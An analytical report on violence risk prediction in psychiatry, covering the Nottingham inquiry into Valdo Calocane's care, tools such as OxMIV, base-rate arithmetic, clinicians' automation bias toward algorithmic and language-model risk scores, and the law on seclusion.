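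In September 2022 the service discharged Valdo Calocane to his family doctor. A doctor told the inquiry that this was "never a good plan" (Salmons and Robinson, 2026, *Discharging Valdo Calocane to GP was 'never a good plan', inquiry hears*). Emma Robinson, a mental health nurse, explained that the team could not find him, and that discharging patients who did not engage was "not uncommon" (Healthcare Management, *Nottingham killer was discharged because trust 'couldn't find him'*). She had also wondered how it would look if something happened while a patient nobody had seen for months was still on the team's list. The family doctor received very little information, and the service did not tell the police (Sky News, 2026, *Mental health services discharged Nottingham killer Valdo Calocane*). Nobody did a risk assessment for the discharge (The Independent, 2026, *Public inquiry examines failings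 that led to 2023 Nottingham attacks*).

Staff had filled in risk assessment forms before then, but some were wrong. On one, they had recorded "no history of violence and aggression", according to Sky News' *Risk assessment forms for Nottingham triple killer were 'fundamentally wrong'*. A later form from September 2021 did not clearly identify how violent or dangerous Calocane was. Another document described him as usually polite and gentle, and the witness questioned about it could not say where the wording came from. Omar Manzar, a psychiatrist who assessed him several times, had not seen the 2020 texts in which Calocane wrote to his brother about breaking people's heads (Sky News).

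The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English health services, found a "series of errors, omissions and misjudgments" in the killer's care. The trust's medical director, Susan Elcock, admitted errors and missed opportunities, according to Healthcare Management's *Trust director admits 'missed opportunities' in care of Nottingham killer*.

### Would a score have helped?

The inquiry's expert on predicting violence was Seena Fazel, a forensic psychiatrist at the University of Oxford. In *Confidential Psychiatric Report*, Fazel (2026) recommends OxMIV, a tool his group built for people with psychosis. A clinician enters 16 facts, including age, sex and earlier violent crime, and the tool estimates the probability of violence within a year. Counsel did not ask Fazel to assess Calocane's case.

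The tool's result would have depended on what staff entered. If they had copied "no history of violence" from the form, the tool would have lost one of its strongest predictors and underestimated his risk. The original version also counts only convictions, although Fazel's group has since produced an English version that includes recorded serious violence that did not lead to a conviction. A record-based model would have had a similar problem because it would have used the same mistaken entries.

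An algorithm using the correct facts would probably have given Calocane a high risk score. But doctors had detained him four times, so they already knew that he could be dangerous when ill. The service then lost contact with him and closed his case. Even with a high score, staff would still have had to find him and give him an injection.

A tool might have helped in a more modest way. Staff who must answer a question about past violence may look for the police record instead of copying the last form. A rule requiring a new assessment before discharge would at least have made the team discuss whether to discharge him. Both benefits come from asking the question and having a procedure, as with the checklists on the Swiss wards, so neither needs an accurate probability. Fazel himself recommends that a team consider the risk of violence before any discharge to a family doctor.

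### Reading backwards from a killing

The demand for violence prediction comes partly from cases like the Nottingham killings. In an opening statement to the Nottingham Inquiry, the bereaved families' side described people lost to the "unmanaged risk" of patients whom services knew to be ill. The inquiry's lawyers then looked for patterns in other killings, and its *Mental Health Related Homicides* (2026) covers 528 cases from the past three decades in which the killer had been in contact with mental health services.

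Four in five killers had been violent before, and 48% had a conviction for violence. In 73% of cases the patient had not taken medication as prescribed, and in 46% the family had raised concerns about risk. The lawyers found failures of risk assessment in 88% of cases.

These figures make the killings look more predictable than they were. Every case in the set ended in a death, and the lawyers warn that the published reports may over-represent cases with prominent failures. Nobody has counted how often services make the same mistakes with patients who never hurt anyone. For example, 96% of the killers were not under a community treatment order, which sets conditions for living outside hospital and allows recall to hospital, but most other patients are not under one either.

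Earlier violence has the same problem. Fazel cites Swedish data in which 23% of people with schizophrenia had been convicted of a violent offence at some point. If that held in England, tens of thousands of patients would share this warning sign with Calocane, and almost none of them will ever kill.

### Rare killings and common assaults

Between 2013 and 2023, courts in England convicted 4,996 people of homicide. Of these, 509 (10%), or about 46 a year, had been in contact with mental health services in the previous year, according to *Annual Report 2026* from the National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health (NCISH) (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026). *Mentally Disordered Offenders* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) gives estimates for England, Wales and Scotland together of 54 patients in 2021, 56 in 2022 and 58 in 2023.

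The charity Hundred Families asked English mental health services directly and arrived at a higher number. *Hundreds killed by NHS mental health patients* (Hagger, 2025) reports the charity's count of at least 392 patients convicted or suspected of killings between 2018 and 2023, or about 65 a year. Nobody can say with confidence how the care of recent killers went wrong, because NCISH stopped collecting detailed data on homicides in 2018 and is only now starting again.

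The victims are usually people the patient knows. In the lawyers' review, 33% were relatives, 15% were current or former partners, 6% were fellow patients or residents, and 2% were providing the killer with a service, such as health care. Patients are far more likely to kill themselves than to kill someone else. Appleby and colleagues count an average of 1,691 patient suicides a year, about 30 times the number of patients convicted of homicide.

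When the inquiry's hearings ended, the charity Rethink Mental Illness (2026) stressed that the overwhelming majority of people with mental illness are not violent and are themselves far more likely to come to harm. Fazel agrees with the first point. About nine in ten Swedish men had no violent conviction in the five years after a first diagnosis of schizophrenia. He disputes the second point for people with this diagnosis. A Swedish study found that, compared with their same-sex siblings, they had seven times the risk of a violent conviction but no higher risk of being the victim of serious violence. The study counted victims only if their injuries led to hospital treatment, so it would have missed most bullying and exploitation.

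Most missed cases are assaults that no inquiry will examine. In the 2024 NHS Staff Survey, about one in seven staff across the health service reported physical violence from patients, relatives or the public in the previous year. On the Toronto wards, about 60% of patients' first violent incidents, which included verbal aggression, followed a DASA score below the threshold of 4. Fazel estimates that about 10% of patients starting treatment for psychosis in England are violent within a year.

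A high score is much more likely to be correct for such common events than for homicide. The DASA produced about 28 high scores for each first incident that followed one. That is an acceptable amount of work if staff respond to a high score with a conversation. For homicide, the corresponding number is in the thousands.

### How many patients to detain

Suppose a hospital detained every patient whom a score flagged, and that detention always prevented the killing. The number of patients it would have to detain to prevent one killing is one divided by the positive predictive value. With p as the base rate:

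**number to detain = [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)] / (sensitivity × p)**

Fazel puts the base rate at about one homicide a year for every 10,000 people with schizophrenia. This fits the English data. About 54% of the killers in the lawyers' review had schizophrenia, or about 25 of 46 a year. At Fazel's rate, 25 killings a year implies about 250,000 people with schizophrenia, or 0.4% of the population, which is a plausible prevalence.

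The best available figures for sensitivity and specificity come from a test of OxMIV on English patients with a first episode of psychosis. When the tool flagged everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, its sensitivity was 71% and its specificity 66%, compared with 40% and 89% for clinicians' unaided judgement. The table applies these rates, and those of two hypothetical better tools, to the 250,000 people.

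| Method (sensitivity / specificity) | Patients flagged | Killings preceded by a flag, of 25 | Patients detained per killing prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxMIV (71% / 66%) | 85,000 | 18 | 4,800 |
| Clinicians (40% / 89%) | 27,500 | 10 | 2,750 |
| Imaginary tool (90% / 90%) | 25,000 | 22–23 | 1,100 |
| Imaginary tool (99% / 99%) | 2,500 | 25 | 100 |

With OxMIV, the country would have to detain about 4,800 people for a year to prevent one killing. It would have to detain 85,000 people in all, far more than its psychiatric beds could hold, and would still miss seven killings. The clinicians' figure is lower because they flag fewer people, but they would miss 15 killings.

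The test measured violence of any kind, and a tool may detect future killers more easily than other violent patients, since most have been violent before. But even if OxMIV flagged every future killer, the false positives alone would keep the number at about 3,400.

Killings of strangers, like those in Nottingham, are rarer still. The National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research, cites an estimate of one such killing a year for every 14 million people. In England that would be about four a year, so OxMIV would flag roughly 30,000 patients for each killer it correctly identified. Nobody, including Fazel, proposes detaining people on this basis. But a politician who promises that better risk assessment will prevent another Nottingham implies that it can find those four people among the 250,000.

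### The case against risk categories

Matthew Large and Christopher Ryan, psychiatrists in Sydney, and George Szmukler, a psychiatrist in London, have argued in a series of papers that clinical decisions should not rest on risk categories. They argue partly from the arithmetic above, which shows that when the harm is rare, a hospital that coerces its high-risk group mostly coerces people who would not have caused it.

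Large and Ryan also point out that much of the harm comes from patients rated as low risk, because there are so many of them. The clearest English evidence is on suicide. Appleby and colleagues found that clinicians had judged the short-term risk to be low or absent in 80% of the patients under 75 who later killed themselves, and in 85% of the older ones. A service that concentrated on high-risk patients would therefore have given less attention to most of the people who died. Large and Ryan conclude that staff should ask each patient about problems they can help with, such as hearing voices, drinking or a lost tenancy, and offer care according to need.

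Szmukler also argues that mental health law is unfair because it allows a state to detain people with a diagnosis for what they might do, while equally dangerous people without one stay free until they commit an offence. Fazel estimates that people with schizophrenia and related disorders account for 5% to 10% of violent incidents in countries like the UK, and people with alcohol or drug disorders for around 15%, yet no one proposes detaining heavy drinkers in advance. Szmukler would instead allow involuntary treatment only when a person cannot make the decision, whether the cause is psychosis or a head injury.

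The fairness objection would hold even for a perfectly accurate score. The other two objections depend more on circumstances. The amount of harm that occurs in the low-risk group depends on the threshold, and the suicide figures reflect clinicians' impressions rather than a tool's scores. The arithmetic is also far more favourable for violence in general than for homicide.

### OxMIV and Fazel's reply

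Fazel's main answer is that services assess risk anyway. A team with too few nurses has to decide whom to visit first, and without a tool it relies on impressions. His group showed 18 clinicians two written cases, and the clinicians disagreed about which was more worrying. He also cites a meta-analysis of 31 studies in which risk scores had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.62 for unstructured judgement. This advantage is real but small for a tool that is supposed to change practice.

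The 2017 paper that introduced OxMIV presented it as a way to identify low-risk patients and so spare most people with psychosis an intensive assessment they did not need. Fazel's group developed and tested it on more than 75,000 people in Sweden. Entering the facts takes 10 to 15 minutes, whereas one study found that the HCR-20, the structured tool that English forensic services commonly use, took about 16 hours of staff time per patient. OxMIV's AUC was 0.89 in the Swedish test, 0.75 in the English one and 0.67 in a Dutch research cohort, a decline similar to that of the record-based models.

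If 10% of new patients become violent within a year, the English results would look like this for every 1,000 patients:

| | OxMIV | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 377 | 139 |
| Flags that are right | 71 (19%) | 40 (29%) |
| Violent patients missed | 29 | 60 |
| Risk among unflagged patients | 4.7% | 7.0% |

Patients flagged by OxMIV are four times as likely to become violent as unflagged ones. But "low risk" is too favourable a label for the unflagged group, since one in 21 of them becomes violent, compared with one in ten of all patients.

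Fazel emphasises the 60% of violent patients whom clinicians missed, and told the Nottingham Inquiry that a service most wants to avoid missing cases. The Dutch developers took the same view. Fazel says less about the 207 additional people whom OxMIV would wrongly flag. Whether they matter depends on how staff respond to a flag. At this cut-off, under the earlier nine-to-one ratio, which suits a mild response such as an offer of help, OxMIV causes the least harm, with 567 units against 639 for the clinicians and 900 for flagging nobody. If staff respond with coercion, and a needless intervention is a third as bad as a missed case, OxMIV causes the most harm, with 393 units against 279 for the clinicians and 300 for flagging nobody.

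Fazel largely agrees with his critics on this. He told the inquiry that risk tools are not accurate enough to be used for "harmful things", such as keeping a patient in hospital longer. He wants a high score to lead to treatment. In randomised trials, antipsychotic drugs cut violence among people with schizophrenia by about 60% compared with a placebo. If every flagged patient went from no medication to regular medication, treating about nine of them would prevent one from becoming violent. The true number would be higher, because many already take the drugs, but it is hundreds of times smaller than the number needed to prevent one homicide. Treatment can also benefit the roughly seven in nine flagged patients who would not have been violent anyway.

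Two weaknesses remain. First, a score does not automatically lead to good treatment. In the English study of OxMIV in use, the tool had little effect on the support clinicians offered, and some clinicians wanted it to suggest next steps. Fazel accepts that a tool without a linked treatment will not change outcomes. Second, the studies he cites measure OxMIV's accuracy, acceptability and modelled benefit, but none shows that using it reduces violence.

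The other is that help and force are harder to separate outside hospital than his rule suggests. In his report, Fazel discusses patients who understand their situation, refuse medication and might become dangerous months later. He thinks doctors should consider a community treatment order for some of them, and that risk tools can inform how services allocate resources in these cases. But these orders are coercive, because a patient who breaks the conditions can end up back in hospital, so using a tool to help choose who gets one partly breaks his rule.

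He is more persuasive on stigma. Clinicians avoid asking about violence for fear of upsetting patients, but the patients and carers his group interviewed mostly welcomed direct questions, especially if staff asked everyone. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because the tool's developers ran the study and, although it covered 141 patients, they interviewed only 12 patients and carers.

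### What English guidance allows

English guidance treats suicide and ward violence differently. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service, tells staff not to use tools or scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who is treated or discharged. It also tells them not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk. NCISH's *Homicide and mental illness in England* links to other NCISH advice that also rejects scales and categories for predicting suicide.

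NICE's 2015 guideline on violence, by contrast, suggests that psychiatric wards consider using the Brøset checklist or the DASA-IV, rather than unstructured judgement alone, to monitor and reduce incidents and to plan how to manage risk.

The two positions are compatible. A ward checklist covers the next 24 hours, when staff are present and can respond, and it expires before it can do much damage to a patient's reputation. A suicide score covers months in which nobody is watching the patient, and it is most likely to be misused to turn away patients who score low. Two randomised trials also support ward checklists. The 2015 text does not recommend secluding anyone because of a score, and the ward evidence gives no reason to read it that way.

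Violence outside hospital, as in Calocane's case, falls between the two. Fazel notes that NICE's schizophrenia guidance recommends a comprehensive multidisciplinary assessment but gives little detail on risk. In its 2016 guidance, the Royal College of Psychiatrists prefers structured professional judgement, such as the HCR-20, to actuarial scores. Fazel considers this out of date, partly because one review found that the rate of violence among patients rated "high" on the HCR-20 ranged from 5% to 95%. He wants every service to use a validated tool at the first assessment and whenever risk rises, and he suggests considering making this a requirement for people with psychosis.

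Taylor will have to decide whether to recommend this. A year-long forecast for a patient living at home is more like the suicide scores NICE rejects than the ward checklists it accepts, so here too a low score should never be a reason to refuse care or close a case. A high score should oblige the service to take a specific step, such as visiting the patient, calling the family or checking with the police, but should not count as grounds for detention. That duty would have required someone to keep looking for Calocane in September 2022.

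## Whether a clinician's review corrects a wrong score

Most proposals for risk scores in psychiatry, including Fazel's, leave the decision to a clinician, who has to notice when the score is wrong. In experiments, clinicians reject some wrong advice but follow much of it. On a ward at night, they also have personal reasons to follow a high score they doubt.

### Cockerill's case for the algorithm and the reply

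Cockerill (2020) argued in *Ethics Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Violence Risk Assessment* that machine learning could improve on existing tools. Those tools have modest predictive value and apply the same fixed factors to everyone, whereas a learning model can adjust after every case. It can also draw on many more rare events than a forensic psychiatrist, who may evaluate fewer than ten spree killers in a career. Cockerill thought that a truly neutral model could counteract racial bias in clinicians' assessments, but warned that a model trained on biased data would repeat the bias.

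Cockerill's article gives two versions of a story about Kyle, an imaginary 19-year-old with depression who becomes fascinated by cannibalism after watching a film. In both, an algorithm that uses his web searches and smartwatch data flags him for imminent violence. In one version, a hospital then holds him for 30 days while he denies any violent intent. In the other, the algorithm puts his risk of violence within a week at 97%, but a human reviewer takes him for an ordinary horror fan and overrules it. Two days later, Kyle murders a 12-year-old neighbour. Cockerill suggests that her family might have a claim, and that people with access to a sufficiently accurate algorithm may have a duty to use it or pass on its results.

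The murder story depends on an accuracy that no violence tool has. Suppose one in 50 people like Kyle became violent within the week and the algorithm caught 80% of them. For 97% of its flags to be right, it would have to leave unflagged about 99.95% of the people who did not become violent. In the earlier ward example, which had the same base rate, only 7.5% of flags were right. A reviewer who overruled one of that tool's flags would usually be correct, and because no violence would follow, the case would not become a story.

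Hogan and colleagues replied in 2021 that Cockerill's main comparison, with software that reads chest X-rays, is flawed. Reading an X-ray doesn't change the lung, whereas acting on a prediction of violence can change the outcome, as in their story about John. They also saw a problem with consent, because an evaluator who cannot tell which parts of the record a model used, or why, cannot explain the assessment to the patient.

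Their most important point concerns the harm done by false positives. Research on offenders suggests that longer detention can increase later offending, and that low-risk people can become more likely to offend when mixed with high-risk ones. Kyle might come home after 30 days with the same problems and less trust in professionals. If this carries over to psychiatric patients, needless detention does harm beyond the loss of liberty, and the threshold for detaining anyone should be higher.

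Cockerill wants psychiatrists to be trained in some computer science and the rules on digital evidence, so that they can explain algorithms to courts and help write policy on detention. Hogan and colleagues want the training to start with the history of risk assessment and the research on race and criminal justice. They also recommend requiring stronger evidence for decisions with more serious consequences, and using tools whose risk factors make psychological sense and can guide treatment.

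Both articles rely on a competent human reader. Hogan and colleagues call it problematic, "if not indefensible", to let such a system operate independently, but they expect improvements under "prudent and judicious oversight". Neither article examines whether clinicians can provide that oversight.

### Three positions on who decides

The case for giving statistics most of the weight goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies and found formulas about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. In *Violent Offenders* (1998), Quinsey, Harris and colleagues called for actuarial methods to replace clinical judgement of dangerousness completely. A formula weighs the same facts consistently, and on this view clinicians who adjust its result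 mostly make it worse because they see too many exceptions. Meehl did accept that a rare, decisive fact should override a formula, for example when it predicts that a man will make his weekly trip to the cinema but he has just broken his leg.

A larger group wants the clinician to decide, with the score as one source of information. In *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare*, Ruan, Hu and ShangGuan (2026) argue that clinicians in mental health care generally must keep ultimate authority and responsibility, and that a recommendation they cannot understand and defend is not clinically valid. They want the law to require a human in every high-risk decision. In the conference abstract *Violence risk prediction in psychiatry* (2026), Fazel describes a similar role for violence models, which could inform how closely a service follows a patient, but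 adds that whether they improve decisions still needs research.

Fazel and his critics Large, Ryan and Szmukler all think the score should play no part in a decision to use force, partly because so many flags are wrong. It should also be excluded because coercion needs a justification specific to this patient at this moment, while a score gives the rate of violence among similar patients.

All three positions have weaknesses. A formula can beat unaided judgement and still be far too inaccurate to justify seclusion. Excluding the score from decisions on force leaves them to the fallible judgement that Meehl criticised. The middle position works only if clinicians can tell good advice from bad. A ward could combine the other two by using the score to decide which patients a nurse visits first and giving it no weight in seclusion orders, but staff would then have to disregard a score they had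 already seen.

### How often clinicians follow wrong advice

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports the experiment closest to a decision on force. The researchers showed 438 clinicians eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. The clinicians chose between sending medical help and calling the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion, and gave some clinicians advice from a language model trained to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

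Without advice, clinicians treated African-American and White men alike. When the biased model recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so nearly tripled, and they became more likely to call the police on African-American men than on White men (odds ratio 1.54, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25). When the same model only flagged a call for risk of violence, it had no detectable effect (0.87, 0.57 to 1.33).

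The wording clearly changed how far clinicians followed the model. The evidence that it removed the racial gap is weaker, because the gap under flags (1.12, 0.76 to 1.65) is statistically compatible with the gap under instructions. Clinicians also may not have noticed the bias. Adam and colleagues suggest that they ignored the flags because there were too many.

A checklist whose protocol prescribes isolation at a score of six is an instruction in this sense. The Melbourne protocol is also an instruction, but it ties each score to mild measures, so clinicians' tendency to comply helps patients. Hospitals could therefore attach instructions for conversation and reassurance to a score and leave out coercive measures.

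Studies of other clinical decisions show how often clinicians accept wrong advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 invented cases each, 11 of which came with wrong recommendations. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) tested a decision aid for diagnosing autism. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product.

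| Decision | Right when the advice was right | Right when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care, mostly nurses (Choudhury and colleagues) | 83.5% | 50.0% |
| Autism diagnosis (*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*) | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

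More experienced radiologists did better but were still wrong more often than right. The nurses trusted wrong recommendations less but accepted half of them, even though the advice was wrong more than half the time and they learned after every case whether it had been correct. The nurse study was a small online pilot, and diagnosing from a written case is not most nurses' job, so the exact rates may not apply to a ward.

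They still give a rough idea of what review could achieve. In the earlier example with a 2% base rate, a score produced 16 correct flags and 196 false ones. If ward staff accepted 83.5% of the correct flags and half of the false ones, about 13 correct and 98 false flags would remain. The share of flags that were correct would rise from 7.5% to 12%, less than half of the 25% that would justify seclusion. To reach 25%, staff would have to accept no more than one in five false flags.

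Review also doesn't help on the four violent days that the score missed, because staff have no flag to review. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) calls this an omission error, a failure to act because the system gave no prompt. Following a wrong prompt is a commission error.

### Explanations, warnings and selective trust

Showing clinicians the reasons behind a score may not help them correct a wrong one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review on medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when advice is hard to check. Clinicians may therefore defer to violence scores, since nobody can check tonight whether a patient will attack someone tomorrow. A list of contributing words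 such as "angry" and "police" might persuade a nurse that a score is right without helping her judge whether it is.

Warnings look more promising. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that warnings made participants less likely to adopt a biased system's errors. Participants classified invented tissue samples, so they could not rely on clinical knowledge. Another approach is for the system to give advice only when its confidence is fairly high. Clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) were less affected by wrong advice with this approach but had more false negatives. Ward staff might likewise read a missing score as "low risk".

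Clinicians can also distrust AI without judging its output well. In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, 83 psychiatrists rated summaries of a patient's notes, some correct and some not. They gave lower ratings if they thought AI had written the summary, whether or not it was accurate. The Dutch nurses who dismissed their model's list may also have done so regardless of its accuracy. Staff need to reject wrong scores much more often than right ones, but no experiment has measured whether they do this with violence scores on a psychiatric ward.

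### Language models as assessors

General-purpose language models can read a whole case file and write a risk assessment, so a clinician may have a fluent report to review as well as a number. Farber (2025), in *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, gave ten invented forensic cases to three criminologists and to the versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini available in September 2024. All rated the risk from 1 to 5 using the HCR-20 framework. The models' ratings averaged 3.4 and the criminologists' averaged 2.8.

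The models relied more on past violence, substance use and diagnosis, while the experts gave credit for recent improvement. In one case an expert noted six months of better impulse control, but Claude rated further violence highly likely based on the same patient's history. The models also recommended intensive treatment more often, and gradual return to the community less often, than the experts did.

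The cases were invented, so there were no outcomes to show who was right. The models agreed with each other more than the experts did, but similar systems can share the same mistake. The published percentages also do not fit the design, because 15% of the experts' 30 ratings, the share reported for the lowest category, would be four and a half ratings. The models' higher average is still plausible. *Large Language Models Versus Expert Clinicians in Crisis Prediction* (2024) had a similar result, in which GPT-4 matched clinicians' sensitivity for suicidal thoughts with a plan but raised more false alarms.

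Irrelevant details can also change a model's score. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, asked four models for the hospitalisation risk of 50 invented patients, then added up to 50 facts such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate. Their abstract reports a significant effect for all models and prompts, but the detailed results are weaker. GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from the starting point under all four prompts, Llama's under three and Claude's under two, though one of Claude's two results did not meet the study's corrected significance threshold. Gemini's scores mostly did not move further away. Newer models may be steadier, and hospitalisation is a different outcome from violence. But psychiatric records are full of such details, and a reviewer could not see which of them had changed the score.

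Farber proposes that the model write a baseline report and the clinician then refine it. If clinicians defer to advice as they did in the other experiments, that order is risky, because the review would start from a report that tends to rate patients higher. Clinicians could instead write their own assessment first and then look for disagreements with the model's report. Nobody has compared the two orders for violence risk.

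### Green's critique of oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human review can make matters worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies. Some ban fully automated decisions, some put the emphasis on staff being free to depart from the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human input. All rely on people being able to judge an algorithm's advice and correct it, but the research he reviews does not support that assumption.

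Green draws two conclusions from this. First, the promise of review legitimises tools that an agency could not otherwise defend, because the agency can answer any complaint about accuracy or bias by saying that a person makes the final decision. Second, when a decision goes wrong, the front-line worker who accepted the score is blamed, rather than the managers who bought the tool or the developers who set the threshold. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a worker a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

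Green would keep human review, but before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that the planned review works in practice. The public would be able to examine the agency's case and reject it.

Some replies accept his evidence but are less pessimistic. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that institutions can plan for fallible overseers, as democracies do for fallible officials. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and the right intentions. The experiment on crisis calls supports this more hopeful view, since a change of wording stopped clinicians from following a biased model.

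Ruan and colleagues would reply that without a responsible clinician, nobody could answer for an error. In psychiatry, one could also reply that the requirement for doctors to assess patients before restraint is much older than the scores, so their review is not a pretext for introducing software.

That last reply supports the doctor's role but does not answer Green's main point, that a hospital can still defend a score whose flags are mostly false by pointing to the doctor. His burden of proof is also practical, because a hospital could give its own nurses simulated shifts with some deliberately wrong scores and count how many of those they catch. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes a similar test with 450 nursing students and 12 nurses, who judged how urgently patients needed care. Accurate predictions improved their performance by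 50% to 60%, and inaccurate ones made it drop sharply, according to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*. Dane Morey, who led the study, argues that people and algorithm together must be able to cope when the algorithm performs badly.

### A high score at three in the morning

Suppose a nurse sees a high violence-risk score for a patient who is pacing the corridor. She thinks a phone call with his sister has made him restless. She can ask the on-call doctor for a seclusion order, or disregard the score and sit with him.

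| | He would have attacked someone | He would have harmed no one |
|---|---|---|
| She has him secluded | No attack, and her decision looks right | No attack, and her decision looks right |
| She overrides the score | An assault, with her override on record | A quiet night that nobody remarks on |

The only cell in which anyone asks her to explain herself is the assault after an override.

The earlier threshold formula shows how strong this pressure could be. In the earlier example, a needless seclusion was a third as bad as a missed assault, and the threshold was 25%. Now imagine a nurse who considers only blame. Managers trace every assault to her override but recognise only one needless seclusion in 20 as a mistake. Blame for needless seclusion then weighs 1/3 × 1/20, or 1/60, and with p as the patient's risk, seclusion is safer for her when:

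**p > (1 − p) × 1/60, which means p > 1.6%**

Few nurses think like that. A more typical nurse might care fully about both harms but also fear the blame for an assault as much as the assault itself. A missed assault then counts as 2 units in her decision instead of 1, and her threshold falls from 25% to about 14%. She would seclude some patients whom she would leave alone if she didn't fear blame.

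Evidence on liability suggests that the fear of rejecting AI advice is reasonable. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American and German adults and German physicians to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a cancer patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, all three groups thought it less reasonable to reject the advice than to accept it. German physicians rated the reasonableness of rejecting it 5.3 out of 7 and of accepting it 6.0. When the AI had recommended non-standard care, the ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice were about the same.

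Chemotherapy dosing is very different from seclusion, but the result suggests that written policy matters. If a hospital's protocol makes seclusion the normal response to a high score, a nurse who overrides the score departs from both the algorithm and standard care. If the protocol states that a score alone never justifies seclusion, her override is consistent with standard care.

Nurses also have some incentive to disregard a high score, since they have to carry out the coercion themselves. The Dutch nurses ignored their model, but that pilot did not prescribe a response to a flag. Their position would be different if the score went into the record and a response were required.

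### What real oversight needs

Reviewers need time to see the patient. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports concern that clinicians rely too heavily on algorithms when they are rushed or overworked. The score in the 2% example produces 212 flags per 1,000 patient-days, or about four a day on a 20-bed ward. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take about an hour of nursing time a day, which a hospital should include in the cost of the software.

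Clinicians also need information that the model did not have. A nurse who only rereads the notes is checking the score against the same source the model used. A phone call with the patient's sister, or knowing that the patient paces every night, could show that the score is wrong. Writing down her judgement before opening the score would help the nurse keep that judgement independent.

Authority means that the nurse can set a score aside without a manager's permission and the doctor can refuse a seclusion order. If the software requires a written reason only for an override, following the score becomes the easier choice on a busy shift, so the software should require a reason either way.

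Training should include the tool's error rates on the nurse's own ward. A nurse who knows that nine in ten "high risk" flags are false will interpret them differently. Staff could also practise on past cases where the score is known to have been wrong. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations despite constant feedback, which suggests that training alone will not be enough.

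A record of overrides lets a hospital judge them together instead of by one violent incident. If nurses on the example ward overrode flags at random, about 7 or 8 of every 100 overrides would precede violence. If only 3 in 100 did, the nurses would probably be choosing well, although their response may also have calmed some patients. If 12 in 100 did, they would be dismissing the wrong flags. The record also has to include the flags that staff followed and what staff did to the patient, and someone has to check the notes for unreported incidents.

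Nurses who are not protected from blame will avoid overriding scores, and few overrides will be recorded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, so staff may treat a score differently depending on which decisions they have to justify. A hospital could examine each seclusion that followed a flag as carefully as each assault that followed an override, and ask in both cases whether the decision was reasonable given what staff knew at the time. The hospital should support a nurse who sat with the patient, noted why he seemed safe and turned out to be wrong, and should require an explanation from a nurse who had a patient locked up without going to see him.

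## European and other laws that require a human decision

Suppose a model uses a patient's records to give him a violence-risk score of 0.72 at the morning handover, and by noon he is in seclusion on a doctor's order. Mental health law determines whether staff may seclude him. Data protection law covers the use of his records, product law covers the software, and discrimination law covers errors that fall more heavily on some groups. The example is set first in a public hospital in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia and later in an American hospital.

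### Can a forecast justify seclusion?

North Rhine-Westphalia's mental health act lets staff confine a patient in a special room only while there is a present and considerable danger to the patient or to other people's important interests, and only if milder means, above all personal attention, cannot avert it. In its rules on detention, the act defines a present danger as a harmful event that is about to happen, or one that nobody can foresee but that special circumstances make likely at any time.

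The hospital's lawyer might argue that a score of 0.72 is such a circumstance, but the score may not be a 72% probability of violence. If the developers gave violent cases extra weight, as Dutch groups did, and violence occurs on 2% of patient-days, the weighting has multiplied the predicted odds by 49. A score of 0.72 has odds of 0.72 / 0.28, or 2.57. Dividing by 49 gives true odds of 0.052, a risk of about 5%. Even a calibrated 72% risk would cover 24 hours, and if it were spread evenly, the chance of an attack in any one hour would be about 5%.

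The score also does not indicate whether a conversation would calm him, so it cannot show that milder means would fail. It is a good reason to send a nurse to check on him. If she finds him raising a chair over another patient, what she sees justifies the order, but if he is asleep, the score does not justify it because there is no danger.

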